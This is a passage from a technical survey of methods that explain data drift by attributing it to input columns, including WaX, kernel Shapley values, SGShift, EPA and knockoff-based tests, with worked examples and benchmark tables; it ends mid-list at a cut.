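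Let $z_{kl}$ be the distance between old row $x_k$ and new row $y_l$, and let $\gamma_{kl}$ be the weight of that pair in the best pairing. The Wasserstein distance is

$$W_p = \Bigl(\sum_{kl} \gamma_{kl}\, z_{kl}^{\,p}\Bigr)^{1/p}, \qquad z_{kl} = \lVert x_k - y_l \rVert_q.$$

The analyst chooses $p$, which controls how much long moves count, and $q$, which determines how the differences in the columns combine into one distance. With $q=2$, $z_{kl}$ is the ordinary straight-line distance. WaX keeps the best pairing fixed and applies two rules:

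1. It divides the total distance among the pairs of rows in proportion to $\gamma_{kl} z_{kl}^{\alpha}$:

$$R_{kl} = \frac{\gamma_{kl}\, z_{kl}^{\,\alpha}}{\sum_{k'l'} \gamma_{k'l'}\, z_{k'l'}^{\,\alpha}}\; W_p.$$

2. It divides each pair's share among the columns in proportion to $\Delta_{kli}^{\beta}$, where $\Delta_{kli}$ is the absolute difference between the two rows in column $i$:

$$R_i = \sum_{k,l} R_{kl}\,\frac{\Delta_{kli}^{\beta}}{\sum_{j} \Delta_{klj}^{\beta}}.$$

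The column scores therefore add up to the Wasserstein distance. Higher values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ concentrate the scores on fewer pairs and fewer columns. Naumann and colleagues set $\alpha = p$ and $\beta = \min(p+2,\,q)$, because very high values of $\beta$ tend to assign almost all of the distance to a few columns.

With $p = q = 2$, a column's score is its average squared difference under the best pairing, divided by the total distance. With unlimited data, the scores for the cylinder of gas with two instruments are as follows.

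| Case | Temperature | Pressure |
|---|---|---|
| A: thermometer reads 1 too high | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| B: heated cylinder, pressure follows | 0.78 | 0.50 |
| C: scrambled temperature column | 0.32 | 0.32 |

WaX gives the working pressure gauge in Case A a score of zero, while a linear domain classifier gives it nearly as much weight as the faulty thermometer. In Case B, WaX attributes part of the distance to each instrument, although the pressure changed only because the temperature did. In these examples, WaX measures how far each column moved, and its scores are close to marginal drift except when only correlations change.

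The scores depend on units, so the analyst has to put the columns on a common scale first. Recording temperatures in Fahrenheit instead of Celsius, for example, multiplies their squared differences by 3.24. With small samples, even two sets of rows from the same distribution do not pair up exactly, so undrifted columns get positive scores too.

Naumann and colleagues report that WaX consistently outperformed their baselines on several datasets and with different versions of the distance. They want the scores to capture how adding or removing an input affects the distance, which is a different task from finding altered columns. In Case B, half a unit of the distance comes from the pressure column, but a mask that marks only the origin of the change would label that column as undrifted.

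### Shapley values that fall below zero

The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is a distance based on a kernel, a function that measures how similar two rows are. For a set of inputs $S$, its square is

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\,k_S(x,x') + \mathbb{E}\,k_S(y,y') - 2\,\mathbb{E}\,k_S(x,y),$$

where $x$ and $x'$ are two random old rows and $y$ and $y'$ two random new ones. It is zero if old rows are as similar to new rows as rows within each sample are to one another.

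*Amortized Linear-time Exact Shapley Value for Product-Kernel Methods* (Mohammadi, Chau and Muandet, 2025) presents PKeX-Shapley, an algorithm for methods whose kernels are a product of one factor per input. The algorithm leaves an input out by replacing its factor with 1, which lets it calculate exact Shapley values without going through every subset of inputs. A direct calculation takes 20 seconds for 20 inputs, while PKeX-Shapley can handle about 1,000 inputs in the same time. Mohammadi and colleagues developed it to explain predictions and extended it to the MMD.

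The same rule can give undrifted inputs negative scores. Suppose input $u$ has not drifted and is independent of the others, and let $\kappa$ be the average of its kernel factor over two random rows. For the usual kernels, $\kappa$ is less than 1. Adding $u$ to a set multiplies all three averages by $\kappa$, so

$$v(S \cup \{u\}) - v(S) = -(1-\kappa)\,v(S).$$

This is zero if the inputs in $S$ have not drifted and negative if they have. An undrifted input makes old and new rows harder to tell apart. Its Shapley value is an average of these reductions.

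In one example, three independent inputs are standard normal in the source data, and their means rise by 2, 0.5 and 0. With a Gaussian kernel of width 1, their Shapley values are 0.35, −0.06 and −0.09. Sorting by signed value ranks the inputs correctly, but sorting by absolute value puts the undrifted input above the one that moved by 0.5. A rule that flagged only positive scores would miss the input that moved by 0.5, because including it reduces the measured drift by more than its own small drift adds.

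A larger example with 20 independent inputs shows how much the kernel width matters. Ten of the means rise by 1 and the other ten stay the same. With a kernel width of 1, each drifted input has a value of about 0.010 and each undrifted one about −0.010. The absolute values differ by only 0.000003, so in a real sample, sorting by absolute value would be little better than guessing. With a width of about 4.5, the values are 0.021 and −0.005, and sorting by either signed or absolute value would probably work.

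Taking absolute values makes sense if the sign of a score shows only the direction of an effect. Here a negative score means that an input reduced the distance, so an experimenter should sort the signed scores from highest to lowest. The problem does not arise with WaX, whose scores are never negative.

### Which alterations separate the methods

Tests of this kind vary widely in how much they demand of a method.

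| Test | Columns | Altered columns | Visible in single columns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated sensors of Kulinski and colleagues | 25 | 1 to 5 | Never |
| DataFix, simulated data | 1,000 | 200 | In 11 of 15 datasets |
| DataFix and FSL-Net, main benchmark | 8 to 198,473 | 5%, 10% or 25% | Usually, except types 3 and 8 |

Single-column tests easily detect random replacement, rounding and large shifts in the mean in most data, so a benchmark made up of these alterations would show little difference between a simple test and a sophisticated method. Shuffling shows that difference most clearly, but only if the chosen columns are related to unaltered ones. Small perturbations and nearest-neighbour predictions help distinguish between methods that can all detect large shifts.

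An average over many manipulations can hide these differences. On the main benchmark, a method that perfectly located every alteration except types 3 and 8, and found nothing in those two, would still have a mean F1 of about 0.79. Barrabés and colleagues found that a version of FSL-Net with only single-column statistics in its summaries scored 0.71. Adding the components that detect relations between columns raised the score to 0.89 after the same training time. But on the simulated sensors, the single-column test had a sensitivity of zero. Benchmarks should therefore report F1 separately for each manipulation.

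In nearly all of these tests, the experimenters alter the chosen columns after collecting or generating the data, so the other columns do not respond. This is realistic for a broken sensor or a software bug. But heating a cylinder also changes the pressure inside it, so a method that flags every column with a new distribution would flag both temperature and pressure. A high F1 score on these benchmarks is therefore good evidence that a method can find corrupted columns, but much weaker evidence that it can find where a real change began.

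## Tests that ask why predictions or accuracy changed

A test that alters columns scores a method on whether it finds every altered column, including any the model ignores. Someone who runs a deployed model usually wants to know which shifts in the data changed its predictions or made it less accurate. To test whether a method can identify those shifts, the experimenter needs a known answer that depends on the model as well as the data.

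### Changes in predictions

The salary test of Shanbhag and colleagues has such an answer because the salary model is a simple formula:

$$\text{salary} = 50{,}000 + 20{,}000\,L + 20{,}000\,E + 5{,}000\,R + 100\,X + 10{,}000\,T.$$

$L$ is 1 for people in Springfield, $E$ is education, $R$ is years of relevant experience, $X$ is years of any experience and $T$ is the type of engineer. About 70% of people live in Springfield, so the bug that records them all as living in the other town lowers the average prediction by 14,000. Adding ten years to everyone's $X$ would raise the average by only 1,000.

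When a model only adds up separate terms, an input's Shapley value for the average prediction is its coefficient times the change in its mean. The Shapley method was therefore certain to rank location far above experience. The domain classifier ranked experience first, but it has no access to the formula, and its data don't show that a year of experience is worth only 100. The test illustrates the difference between the two questions well, but it is weak evidence about more complicated models. It also uses only one dataset, and Shanbhag and colleagues present the comparison in charts without computing a score.

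They also give a small example with an interaction, using the model $f = xz + y + z$ and three rows of data before and after the drift.

| | Rows $(x, y, z)$ | Predictions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | (1, 1, 1), (2, 2, 2), (3, 3, 3) | 3, 8, 15 | 8.67 |
| Target | (3, 1, 2), (1, 2, 3), (2, 3, 1) | 9, 8, 6 | 7.67 |

Each column contains the values 1, 2 and 3 in both periods, so no test of a single column would detect drift. The average prediction still falls by 1 because large values of $x$ no longer occur with large values of $z$. Shanbhag and colleagues suggest pairing each target row with the source row whose prediction has the same rank. With this pairing, the Shapley values are −0.5 for $x$, 0 for $y$ and −0.5 for $z$.

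### Changes in the explanations

A model's predictions can also keep the same distribution while its inputs change. Shanbhag and colleagues, who leave this problem to future work, give the example of a face-detection camera that slowly rotates on a failing hinge. The model keeps working for a while, but the parts of the image it relies on have already moved.

Mougan and colleagues proposed an explanation-shift detector in 2023 that could give an early warning in such cases. As Lyu and colleagues describe it, the detector takes a model trained on source data, computes SHAP values for the source and target rows, and runs a two-sample test on the two sets. It does not need labels from the target data.

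On the lender's data, the SHAP value for loan size is +7 percentage points for a large loan and −3 for a small one. The share of applicants with a value of +7 rises from 30% to 60%, so the detector should raise an alarm. The lender's model doesn't use the evening column, so that column's SHAP value is zero for everyone, before and after the update. The best classifier for telling old explanations from new ones would be right 65% of the time, against 68% for a classifier that uses the columns themselves, because the second classifier can also use the change in the evening column.

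In the three-row example, the average SHAP values of $x$ and $z$ both fall from 0 to −0.5, while the SHAP values of $y$ are −1, 0 and 1 in both periods. The detector can therefore pick up a change in the relation between inputs that single-column tests miss.

However, it cannot detect the effect of the layoffs. The job column has the same distribution as before and the lender's model has not changed, so the SHAP values have the same distribution too. Lyu and colleagues also note that the detector does not identify which inputs are responsible for a change in the relation between inputs and label.

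### Dividing a loss of accuracy among causal mechanisms

With labels from the target data, a method can explain the model's errors directly. *Why did the Model Fail?* uses Shapley values to divide a change in performance among causal mechanisms. The value of a set of mechanisms is how much the model's average loss would change if only those mechanisms changed.

Nobody has data from a world in which only some of the mechanisms changed. The method simulates it by giving each source row a weight, which is a product of one ratio for each changed mechanism:

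$$w_j = \frac{q(x_j \mid PA_j)}{p(x_j \mid PA_j)}.$$

Two domain classifiers are enough to estimate each ratio, one using the variable and its parents in the causal graph and the other using only the parents. The analyst must know the graph and observe every variable, and the source data must cover all the values that occur in the target data.

The researchers first checked the method against a case with an exact solution. The input $X$ is normal with variance $\sigma_X^2$, and its mean moves from $\mu_1$ to $\mu_2$. The label is $\theta X$ plus noise, and $\theta$ changes from $\theta_1$ to $\theta_2$. The model predicts $\phi X$, and the loss is the squared error. The two contributions to the change in loss are

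$$\text{input:}\quad \tfrac{1}{2}(\mu_2^2-\mu_1^2)\bigl[(\theta_2-\phi)^2+(\theta_1-\phi)^2\bigr],$$

$$\text{label given input:}\quad \bigl(\sigma_X^2+\tfrac{1}{2}\mu_1^2+\tfrac{1}{2}\mu_2^2\bigr)\bigl[(\theta_2-\phi)^2-(\theta_1-\phi)^2\bigr].$$

Suppose that the mean of $X$ falls from 1 to 0.5, $\theta$ falls from 1 to 0.5, $\phi$ is 0.9 and $\sigma_X^2$ is 0.5. The change in the label's relation to $X$ then adds 0.169 to the loss. The change in $X$ reduces the loss by 0.064 because the model's errors, apart from the noise, are proportional to $X$, and $X$ is now closer to zero.

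With 10,000 rows from each period, the estimates agreed with the formulas apart from some random variation, which can be large. A separate study of sample size used the numbers in this example. With 1,000 rows and boosted trees to estimate the weights, the root-mean-square error for the label's contribution was 0.18 (a mean squared error of 0.031), larger than the contribution itself. With 50,000 rows, the error was about 0.04. Logistic regression was more accurate at 1,000 rows, with an error of 0.10, but hardly improved with more data because it was too simple to capture the change.

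An experiment with coloured digits shows that the answer depends on the model. The label indicates whether a handwritten digit is at least 5, with a quarter of the labels flipped, and the colour matches the label in 85% of the source images. The researchers trained one network in the usual way and another with a technique that discourages reliance on colour. When they changed how colour related to the label, the first network lost accuracy and the method attributed the loss to the colour mechanism. For the second network, the method attributed almost nothing to that mechanism, even though a mask of altered mechanisms would be the same for both networks.

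The largest test with a known answer used a generative model that produces faces with chosen attributes, such as glasses or a moustache. The researchers randomly altered between one and six of nine mechanisms and measured how a classifier's accuracy changed. They then flagged as many mechanisms as they had altered, choosing those with the largest attributions. The last column of the table shows the share of flags that would be correct if chosen at random.

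| Altered mechanisms | Share found | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 0.72 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.44 |
| 5 | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| 6 | 0.91 | 0.67 |

The method did much better than chance, although 0.91 with six altered mechanisms is less impressive than 0.90 with three. A score of 1 every time could not be expected, because the mask includes mechanisms that changed without affecting the classifier. The researchers acknowledge this mismatch and reduced it by keeping only runs in which accuracy changed by at least one percentage point, but those runs can still contain some harmless changes.

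In all these tests, the method receives the same causal graph that generated the data. This matters because the loss can change by the same amount whether $X$ causes $Y$ and the mean of $X$ moves, or $Y$ causes $X$ and the mean of $Y$ moves. The attributions should differ between the two cases, and only the graph determines which is right.

The researchers therefore tried the method with wrong graphs. In the two-variable case, they changed only the relation of $Y$ to $X$. When they reversed the arrow in the graph, the method split the change between both mechanisms instead of attributing it all to one. On synthetic data with five variables, they treated each variable's own distribution as a separate mechanism. The method then attributed large effects to an input whose distribution had changed only because of changes elsewhere. So the tests support the method only for users who have a good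 graph.

The paper also includes a hospital example in which the answer was partly known, because the researchers had removed many older patients from the training data. They trained a model to predict deaths using records from hospitals in the Midwest, then applied it to patients in the South. The method attributed 29.5% of the increase in error to age. When they added more older patients to the training data, the increase in error shrank by 36.6%, which suggests that age was a sensible place to intervene. The exact share is doubtful, though, because they used only 250 patients from the South and the estimates had varied considerably in the study of sample size.

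### Finding inputs with a changed relation to the label

Lyu and colleagues developed SGShift to find inputs whose relation to the label has changed, without a causal graph. It keeps the source model $h_S$ fixed and adds a correction fitted to the target data:

$$g\bigl(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X]\bigr) = h_S(X) + \delta_1 X_1 + \dots + \delta_d X_d.$$

The link function $g$ puts the expected label on a scale where the terms can be added. For a yes-or-no label, this scale is usually the log-odds. A penalty on the size of the coefficients $\delta_j$ sets most of them to exactly zero, and the inputs with nonzero coefficients form the explanation.

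An analyst could instead fit separate models to the source and target data and compare them. Lyu and colleagues argue that this combines the errors of both models, and that the target model may be poor if there are few target rows. Their method only has to learn the difference between source and target.

If the source model was wrong before the drift, the basic method may mistake an old error for a change. Suppose the lender's model had always underestimated the risk of large loans by two points. The correction would then include loan size, even if its relation to default had not changed. SGShift-A, the absorption variant, fits two corrections at once, one shared by both periods and one for the target period only. The shared correction has a lower penalty, so it should absorb old errors first. SGShift-K adds knockoff copies of the inputs and selects inputs that are clearly more useful than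 their copies.

Lyu and colleagues built their main tests from three sets of medical records. Two have yes-or-no labels: readmission of diabetes patients, with 33 inputs, and hospitalisation for COVID-19, with 30. The third, SUPPORT2, has 64 inputs and is used to predict hospital costs. The source and target rows come from groups that really differ, such as COVID-19 patients before and after the arrival of the Omicron variant. Only the labels are artificial:

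1. Fit a "generator" model to the real source labels, and use it to give every source row a new label.
2. Choose some inputs at random. Add terms in those inputs to the generator's output on the scale of $g$, and use the result to label the target rows.
3. Train a "base" model on the newly labelled source rows.
4. Give the base model and the data to SGShift, vary the penalty to obtain a ranking of the inputs, and compute the AUC against the chosen inputs.

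The generator and the base model can each be a decision tree, a linear or logistic regression, a boosted set of trees or a support-vector machine. Of the 16 combinations for each dataset, four are matched (both models are the same kind) and twelve are mismatched. Only a few inputs shifted in the sparse runs, while more than 60% shifted in the dense runs.

All three rival methods train one model on the source data and another on the target data:

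- Diff, which Lyu and colleagues built themselves, fits a sparse regression to the difference between the two models' predictions.
- WhyShift, which Liu, Wang and colleagues introduced in 2023, fits a decision tree to that difference to find regions where the models disagree. Lyu and colleagues count every input that the tree uses as shifted.
- SHAP ranks the inputs by how much their Shapley values differ between the two models. It is adapted from the explanation-shift detector but, unlike the original, uses labels from the target data.

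The table gives the AUC for each method.

| Dataset and models | Diff | WhyShift | SHAP | SGShift | SGShift-A | SGShift-K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, diabetes, matched | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Sparse, diabetes, mismatched | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| Sparse, COVID-19, matched | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| Sparse, COVID-19, mismatched | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.97 |
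| Sparse, SUPPORT2, matched | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Sparse, SUPPORT2, mismatched | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| Dense, diabetes, matched | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Dense, diabetes, mismatched | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| Dense, COVID-19, matched | 0.79 | 0.65 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| Dense, COVID-19, mismatched | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.93 |
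| Dense, SUPPORT2, matched | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Dense, SUPPORT2, mismatched | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.92 |

SGShift-K had the highest AUC in every row, 0.09 to 0.30 above the best competing method. The other two variants also usually scored higher than the competing methods, but SHAP scored higher than both in the dense COVID-19 runs. That difference is uncertain because SHAP's confidence interval in the matched runs is ±0.10.

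The absorption variant, SGShift-A, did not help in the mismatched settings, where it should have been most useful. It averages 0.81 over the six mismatched rows, the same as the basic method, and it did worse than the basic method in the sparse, mismatched COVID-19 runs.

WhyShift scored low partly because it was not designed for this task. It is designed to find regions of the data, and a tree that uses only a few inputs cannot include most of the shifted inputs in a dense run. If Lyu and colleagues scored its output as a set, it was also at a disadvantage against methods that rank every input.

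A high AUC does not guarantee that a method will flag many inputs. Lyu and colleagues repeated the main tests with a version of SGShift-K that formally controls the false discovery rate. In the sparse runs, no more than 5% of its flags were wrong on average. It found over 90% of the shifted inputs on SUPPORT2 and about 75% on the COVID-19 data. On the diabetes data, it found 50% in matched runs but only 21% in mismatched ones, even though the ranking for the latter had an AUC of 0.86.

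### Harder cases for SGShift

Further tests used fully synthetic inputs, with 1,000 rows in each period and a fifth of the inputs shifted. With 500 inputs, every SGShift variant had an AUC above 0.9 in matched runs and above 0.8 in mismatched ones, while the competing methods did much worse. In another test with 500 inputs, Lyu and colleagues raised the correlation between neighbouring inputs from 0.1 to 0.9, and the variants still averaged an AUC above 0.8.

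SGShift-K's advantage shrank when the labels were noisy. With 200 inputs and as much noise as signal, the other two variants kept an AUC above 0.9. SGShift-K fell behind them because its comparisons with the knockoffs became unreliable, but it was still more than 0.15 ahead of the rivals. SGShift-K was also the method that needed so few target rows in the earlier test on hospital records.

The generator in these tests shares important assumptions with SGShift. Both add a separate term for each shifted input, and in the main sparse runs only a few inputs shift. Lyu and colleagues also tested several departures from this pattern. The dense runs don't limit the shift to a few inputs. In another test, every input shifted slightly and a few by at least ten times as much, and SGShift-K still found the large shifts with an AUC above 0.9.

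They also created shifts through interactions, where the effect of one input depended on the value of another. SGShift-K, with no interaction terms in its correction, scored 0.92 in matched runs and 0.89 in mismatched ones. SHAP, the best competing method, scored 0.80 and 0.78. Adding interaction terms to SGShift-K made it slightly worse.

None of these checks changes the scale on which the shift occurs, and the scale can affect which inputs belong in the answer. The layoffs raised the chance of default by five percentage points for every applicant with a long-held job. In percentage points, the job column alone describes the change. In log-odds, the change also depends on loan size. The increase is 0.75 for applicants with small loans, whose risk rose from 5% to 10%, but 0.35 for those with large loans, whose risk rose from 15% to 20%. With unlimited data and a negligible penalty, SGShift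 would give the job column a coefficient of about 0.46 and loan size a coefficient of about −0.23.

Both inputs are correct on the log-odds scale under Lyu and colleagues' definition. If a benchmark changed the probabilities directly, its mask would contain only the job column, and flagging loan size would count as a false positive. Lyu and colleagues avoid this problem by making the change on the same scale as the correction, so their tests cannot show how much the problem matters for yes-or-no labels in practice.

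Lyu and colleagues looked for evidence that sparse corrections suit real data. On the original medical records, with the real labels, SGShift recovered 90% of the lost performance using less than a third of the inputs, while reweighting the data to correct for covariate shift recovered at most 15%. They also found 87 cases in which an income model trained on one US state did worse in another, and SGShift corrected all of them using fewer than half of the inputs. They note that these results show a small correction can repair the predictions, but don't establish that only a few relations changed.

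### Explaining a shift without target labels

SGShift needs labels from the target data, but a lender may wait years to learn who defaults. Amoukou and colleagues designed their reweighting method, Entropic Projection Alignment (EPA), for this situation. After matching the histograms of a few chosen columns to the target data, it checks how closely the histograms of all the columns match.

In the gas cylinder example, when the cylinder heats up, reweighting the rows by temperature also corrects the pressure, so EPA should select only the temperature. When the thermometer reads too high, reweighting by temperature also raises the pressure, although the real pressure readings have not changed, so EPA needs both columns. When a logging error scrambles the temperature column, every histogram already matches, so EPA finds nothing.

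Amoukou and colleagues tested it on shifts that they made by splitting real data on one input at a time. For a numerical input such as age, the procedure is as follows:

1. Divide the rows at the median into two groups, A and B.
2. Move a random tenth of B into A to form the source data.
3. Use the rest of B as the target data.
4. Count the method as correct if it selects the input used for the split.

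For a categorical input, one category is separated from the others. Repeating this over three datasets on income, credit and health gave 292 shifts. The shifts are large. After a split at the median, about 9% of source rows and all target rows come from group B. Columns correlated with the split column also change, but their distribution given that column does not, so the split column is the right answer under the conditional definition of drift.

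In a second set of tests, the experimenters also changed how common each label was, resampling the data so that 20% of the source rows and 50% of the target rows had a positive label. EPA has no access to the target labels in these sparse joint shifts, so it tries different values for the share of positive labels and keeps the one that gives the best match.

The comparison methods were two versions of SEES, which Chen, Zaharia and Zou introduced in 2022. SEES also assumes that the shift comes from a few inputs and possibly the label, but it estimates the ratio of the target density to the source density directly. SEES-C uses continuous inputs, and SEES-D first divides them into bins.

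The detection rate is the share of shifts for which a method was correct. The correlation score gives partial credit for choosing a column correlated with the right one. A method that chose only a column with a correlation of 0.8 to the right one would score 0 for detection and 0.8 for correlation. Amoukou and colleagues group the results by how much the model's error changed. The table covers covariate shifts in which the error fell by up to 7.5 percentage points or stayed the same, and joint shifts in which it rose by about 15 to 21 points.

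| Method | Covariate shift: detection | Covariate shift: correlation | Joint shift: detection | Joint shift: correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPA | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.73 |
| SEES-C | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| SEES-D | 0.29 | 0.35 | 0.23 | 0.09 |

For the covariate shifts, EPA found the exact input more often than SEES-C, but their correlation scores were almost the same. When SEES-C missed, it apparently tended to choose a close substitute.

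Results differed for the joint shifts, where EPA had a correlation score of 0.73 and a detection rate of 0.86. The right input has a correlation of 1 with itself, so a method that always selected a single input could not have a correlation score below its detection rate. The gap suggests that EPA often selected extra, weakly related inputs, which lowered its average correlation. SEES-C found the right input nearly as often and probably added fewer wrong ones. Amoukou and colleagues conclude that EPA did better across most groups of shifts, but they give no error bars because a full run took about a week per method. EPA took 4.6 seconds on average to compute the weights, while SEES-C took 448.

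The splits suit both methods because each shift comes from a single input, with or without the label, and the source data always include some rows like those in the target data, which reweighting requires. The tests also contain no scrambled columns or other changes that leave the histograms unchanged. Amoukou and colleagues used real differences between US states and years as well, but only to test estimates of the model's error and ways of reducing it, since the right explanation for those shifts is unknown.

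The known answer in the split tests also doesn't depend on the model. If the experimenters split the lender's data on the evening column, that column would be the right answer even though the model ignores it. Amoukou and colleagues describe the task as finding the inputs responsible for changes in performance, but the detection rate measures how often a method finds the input that changed. To test whether a method finds the responsible inputs, they would need to measure how much each input contributes to the change in error, as the researchers did in the exact case with one input and one label.

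## Correlated inputs and false blame

Attribution scores identify the wrong column mainly because inputs are correlated. If all the inputs are independent, a column whose distribution stayed the same doesn't improve a domain classifier's predictions. If they are correlated, an unchanged column can receive credit because it makes a changed column more informative, and a changed column can lose credit to a near copy of itself.

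### What correlation does to a domain classifier

Suppose the lender measures some of its columns in standard deviations. After the software update, the mean requested amount rises by 1. Mean card debt, which is unrelated to the other columns, rises by 0.8. If the data are normal, the best linear domain classifier gives card debt a weight of 0.80. The weight of the requested amount depends on which third column is in the table:

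- **Income** has a correlation of 0.7 with the requested amount and keeps its distribution, so people now ask for more at the same income. A large request is stronger evidence of a recent application if the applicant earns little. The weights are 1.96 for the requested amount and −1.37 for income, so a ranking by size puts unchanged income above card debt, much as the working pressure gauge in Case A shared the blame with the faulty thermometer.
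- **The insurance premium** depends on the requested amount, with a correlation of 0.8, and rises by 0.8 as a result. The best weights are 1 and 0, but analysts often stabilise such a fit. Adding 0.2 to each variance in the formula, for example, changes the weights to 0.70 and 0.20.
- **The monthly instalment** is nearly a copy of the requested amount, with a correlation of 0.98, and also rises by 1. Each gets a weight of 0.51, which puts both below card debt, although both drifted further.

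Dropping a column and retraining the classifier makes the problem with near copies worse. The best possible accuracy falls from 74.0% to 73.9% without the instalment, and to 69.2% without card debt.

### Leaving an input out of a Shapley value

Computing Shapley values requires a rule for leaving an input out. Marginal sampling replaces the input's value with one from a random source row. Conditional sampling draws the replacement only from source rows that match the current row in the columns that are kept. Marginal sampling can pair a large loan with a tiny instalment, a combination absent from the classifier's training data. Conditional sampling avoids this but requires a good estimate of how the columns depend on one another.

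The table shows Shapley values for the classifier's log-odds, averaged over the target rows. Each cell lists the value for the requested amount first, then the value for the third column. The value for card debt is 0.64 in every case.

| Third column | Classifier weights | Marginal sampling | Conditional sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 1.96, −1.37 | 1.96, 0 | 1.48, 0.48 |
| Insurance premium | 1.00, 0 | 1.00, 0 | 0.68, 0.32 |
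| Instalment, classifier uses both | 0.51, 0.51 | 0.51, 0.51 | 0.51, 0.51 |
| Instalment, classifier uses only the amount | 1.00, 0 | 1.00, 0 | 0.51, 0.49 |

Marginal sampling gives a column a score of zero if the classifier doesn't use it. The instalment can therefore score 0.51 or 0, depending on which of two almost equally accurate classifiers the analyst trains. Conditional sampling removes this dependence, but it also gives a nonzero score to the premium, which the classifier doesn't use.

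Income scores zero under marginal sampling only because its positive and negative contributions cancel. SHAP rankings usually average absolute values, which would give income 1.10 and card debt 0.83, so income, the unchanged column, would again rank higher.

Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *MCIR*, point out that such differences arise because the two kinds of Shapley value measure different things, so neither is simply wrong. Their score measures how much information an input gives about a model's output beyond what a few closely related inputs already provide. An input fully determined by those related inputs scores zero, so exact copies of a useful input would all score zero. In their experiments on explaining models, the score's advantage was clearest when they added near-duplicate inputs, and results on real data were mixed.

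### Decoys that attract the same false credit

False credit can also be measured with model-X knockoffs, which are artificial columns that serve as decoys. *Deep Knockoffs* (Romano, Sesia and Candès, 2018) gives two requirements for them. Swapping any column with its knockoff must leave the joint distribution of all the real and artificial columns unchanged, and the knockoffs may depend on the label only through the real columns. In a drift test, the label is whether the row comes from the source or the target data.

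A shuffled copy of a column, like those in Boruta, doesn't meet the first requirement because it loses its relation to the other columns. A shuffled premium would not rise with the requested amount, so the real premium would get a higher attribution and appear to have drifted. A knockoff keeps that relation. With normally distributed data and knockoffs as distinct from the originals as possible, the premium and its knockoff both rise by 0.8. The requested amount rises by 1, but its knockoff rises by only 0.6.

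The standard procedure has four steps:

1. Train a model on the real columns and the knockoffs together, treating both alike.
2. Compute an importance $Z_j$ for each real column and $\tilde Z_j$ for its knockoff.
3. Take the contrast $W_j = Z_j - \tilde Z_j$. For an undrifted input, it is as likely to be negative as positive.
4. Flag every column whose contrast reaches a threshold. The threshold is the smallest positive $t$ that satisfies

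$$\frac{1 + N_-(t)}{N_+(t)} \le q.$$

Here $q$ is the acceptable false discovery rate, $N_+(t)$ is the number of contrasts at or above $t$, and $N_-(t)$ is the number at or below $-t$, used as an estimate of how many flags are false. If 15 contrasts are at least 0.3 and two are −0.3 or lower, the ratio is $(1 + 2)/15 = 0.2$, so at $q = 0.2$ the procedure can flag all 15 columns.

*Knockoff-C2ST*, a 2026 paper apparently public only as an abstract, applies this idea to the domain classifier. The method adds knockoffs to the classifier's inputs and selects inputs using a contrast that is equally likely to be positive or negative for those that haven't drifted. The null hypothesis for each input is that it has not drifted conditionally. If the knockoffs meet the swapping requirement exactly, the method controls the false discovery rate at the chosen level, even in small samples.

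According to the abstract, ordinary importance scores produced severe false discoveries when inputs were dependent, and a column that merely predicts a drifted one could score higher than the drifted column itself. Knockoff-C2ST kept the false discovery rate near its target but found few drifted inputs. Contrasts based on tree importance or on differences in the classifier's loss were conservative. Combining selections from repeated runs gave "nonzero but still limited recovery", which suggests the simpler versions often found nothing. The abstract has no error rates or sample sizes, so the size of these effects is unclear.

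The selection rule may explain some of the missed inputs. At $q = 0.1$, the ratio can be low enough only if at least ten columns have contrasts above the threshold. The lender has ten columns, so if Knockoff-C2ST uses the standard rule, it would flag all ten at that level if every contrast were positive and none otherwise.

Strong correlation is another likely cause. If two normal columns have a correlation of 0.98, knockoffs that are equally distinct from their originals must each have a correlation of at least 0.96 with them. The contrasts will then be small even for drifted inputs. Knockoffs also vary between random draws, so Lyu and colleagues combine the results of many draws in SGShift-K. *Semi-knockoffs*, a related method that aims to avoid losing data to a train–test split, might also find more inputs, but it addresses ordinary variable selection.

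Romano and colleagues note that the guarantee requires knowing the inputs' exact distribution, which is rarely possible with real tables, so they train a neural network to produce approximate knockoffs. *When Knockoffs fail* (2024) found that common generators violate the swapping requirement, especially when the inputs depend strongly on one another. The paper detects these violations with a classifier two-sample test and proposes building each knockoff from a prediction of its column from all the others. This restored error control on simulated data.

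Drift adds the question of which period to learn the distribution from. *On the Construction of Knockoffs in Case-Control Studies* (Barber and Candès, 2018) answers the same question for medical studies that compare patients with healthy people. An input that satisfies the null hypothesis has the same conditional distribution in both groups, so valid knockoffs can come from either group or any mixture of the two. A lender with years of old applications and a few hundred new ones could therefore build its knockoffs from the old data alone.

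Knockoff-C2ST could still flag the lender's income column even with perfect knockoffs. Applicants who ask for a given amount now earn less on average than before. This violates the null hypothesis that Knockoff-C2ST tests for income, so the flag counts as correct. A benchmark whose mask marks only altered columns would count the same flag as a false positive.

With the near copies, a method that tests conditional drift can instead miss both of the columns that moved most. The requested amount and the instalment each rise by one standard deviation, but once either is known, the other moves by only a tenth of its remaining standard deviation. A simple test would need about 1,550 rows per period to detect a shift of that size reliably, compared with 16 for the rise in either column alone.

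### The attribution impossibility result

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, argue that correlated inputs make a fully satisfactory ranking impossible. Their preprint defines three properties:

- A ranking is faithful to a model if it puts input $j$ above input $k$ whenever the model's attribution for $j$ is higher.
- It is stable if it is the same for every model that the training procedure could produce.
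- It is complete if it orders every pair of inputs, without ties.

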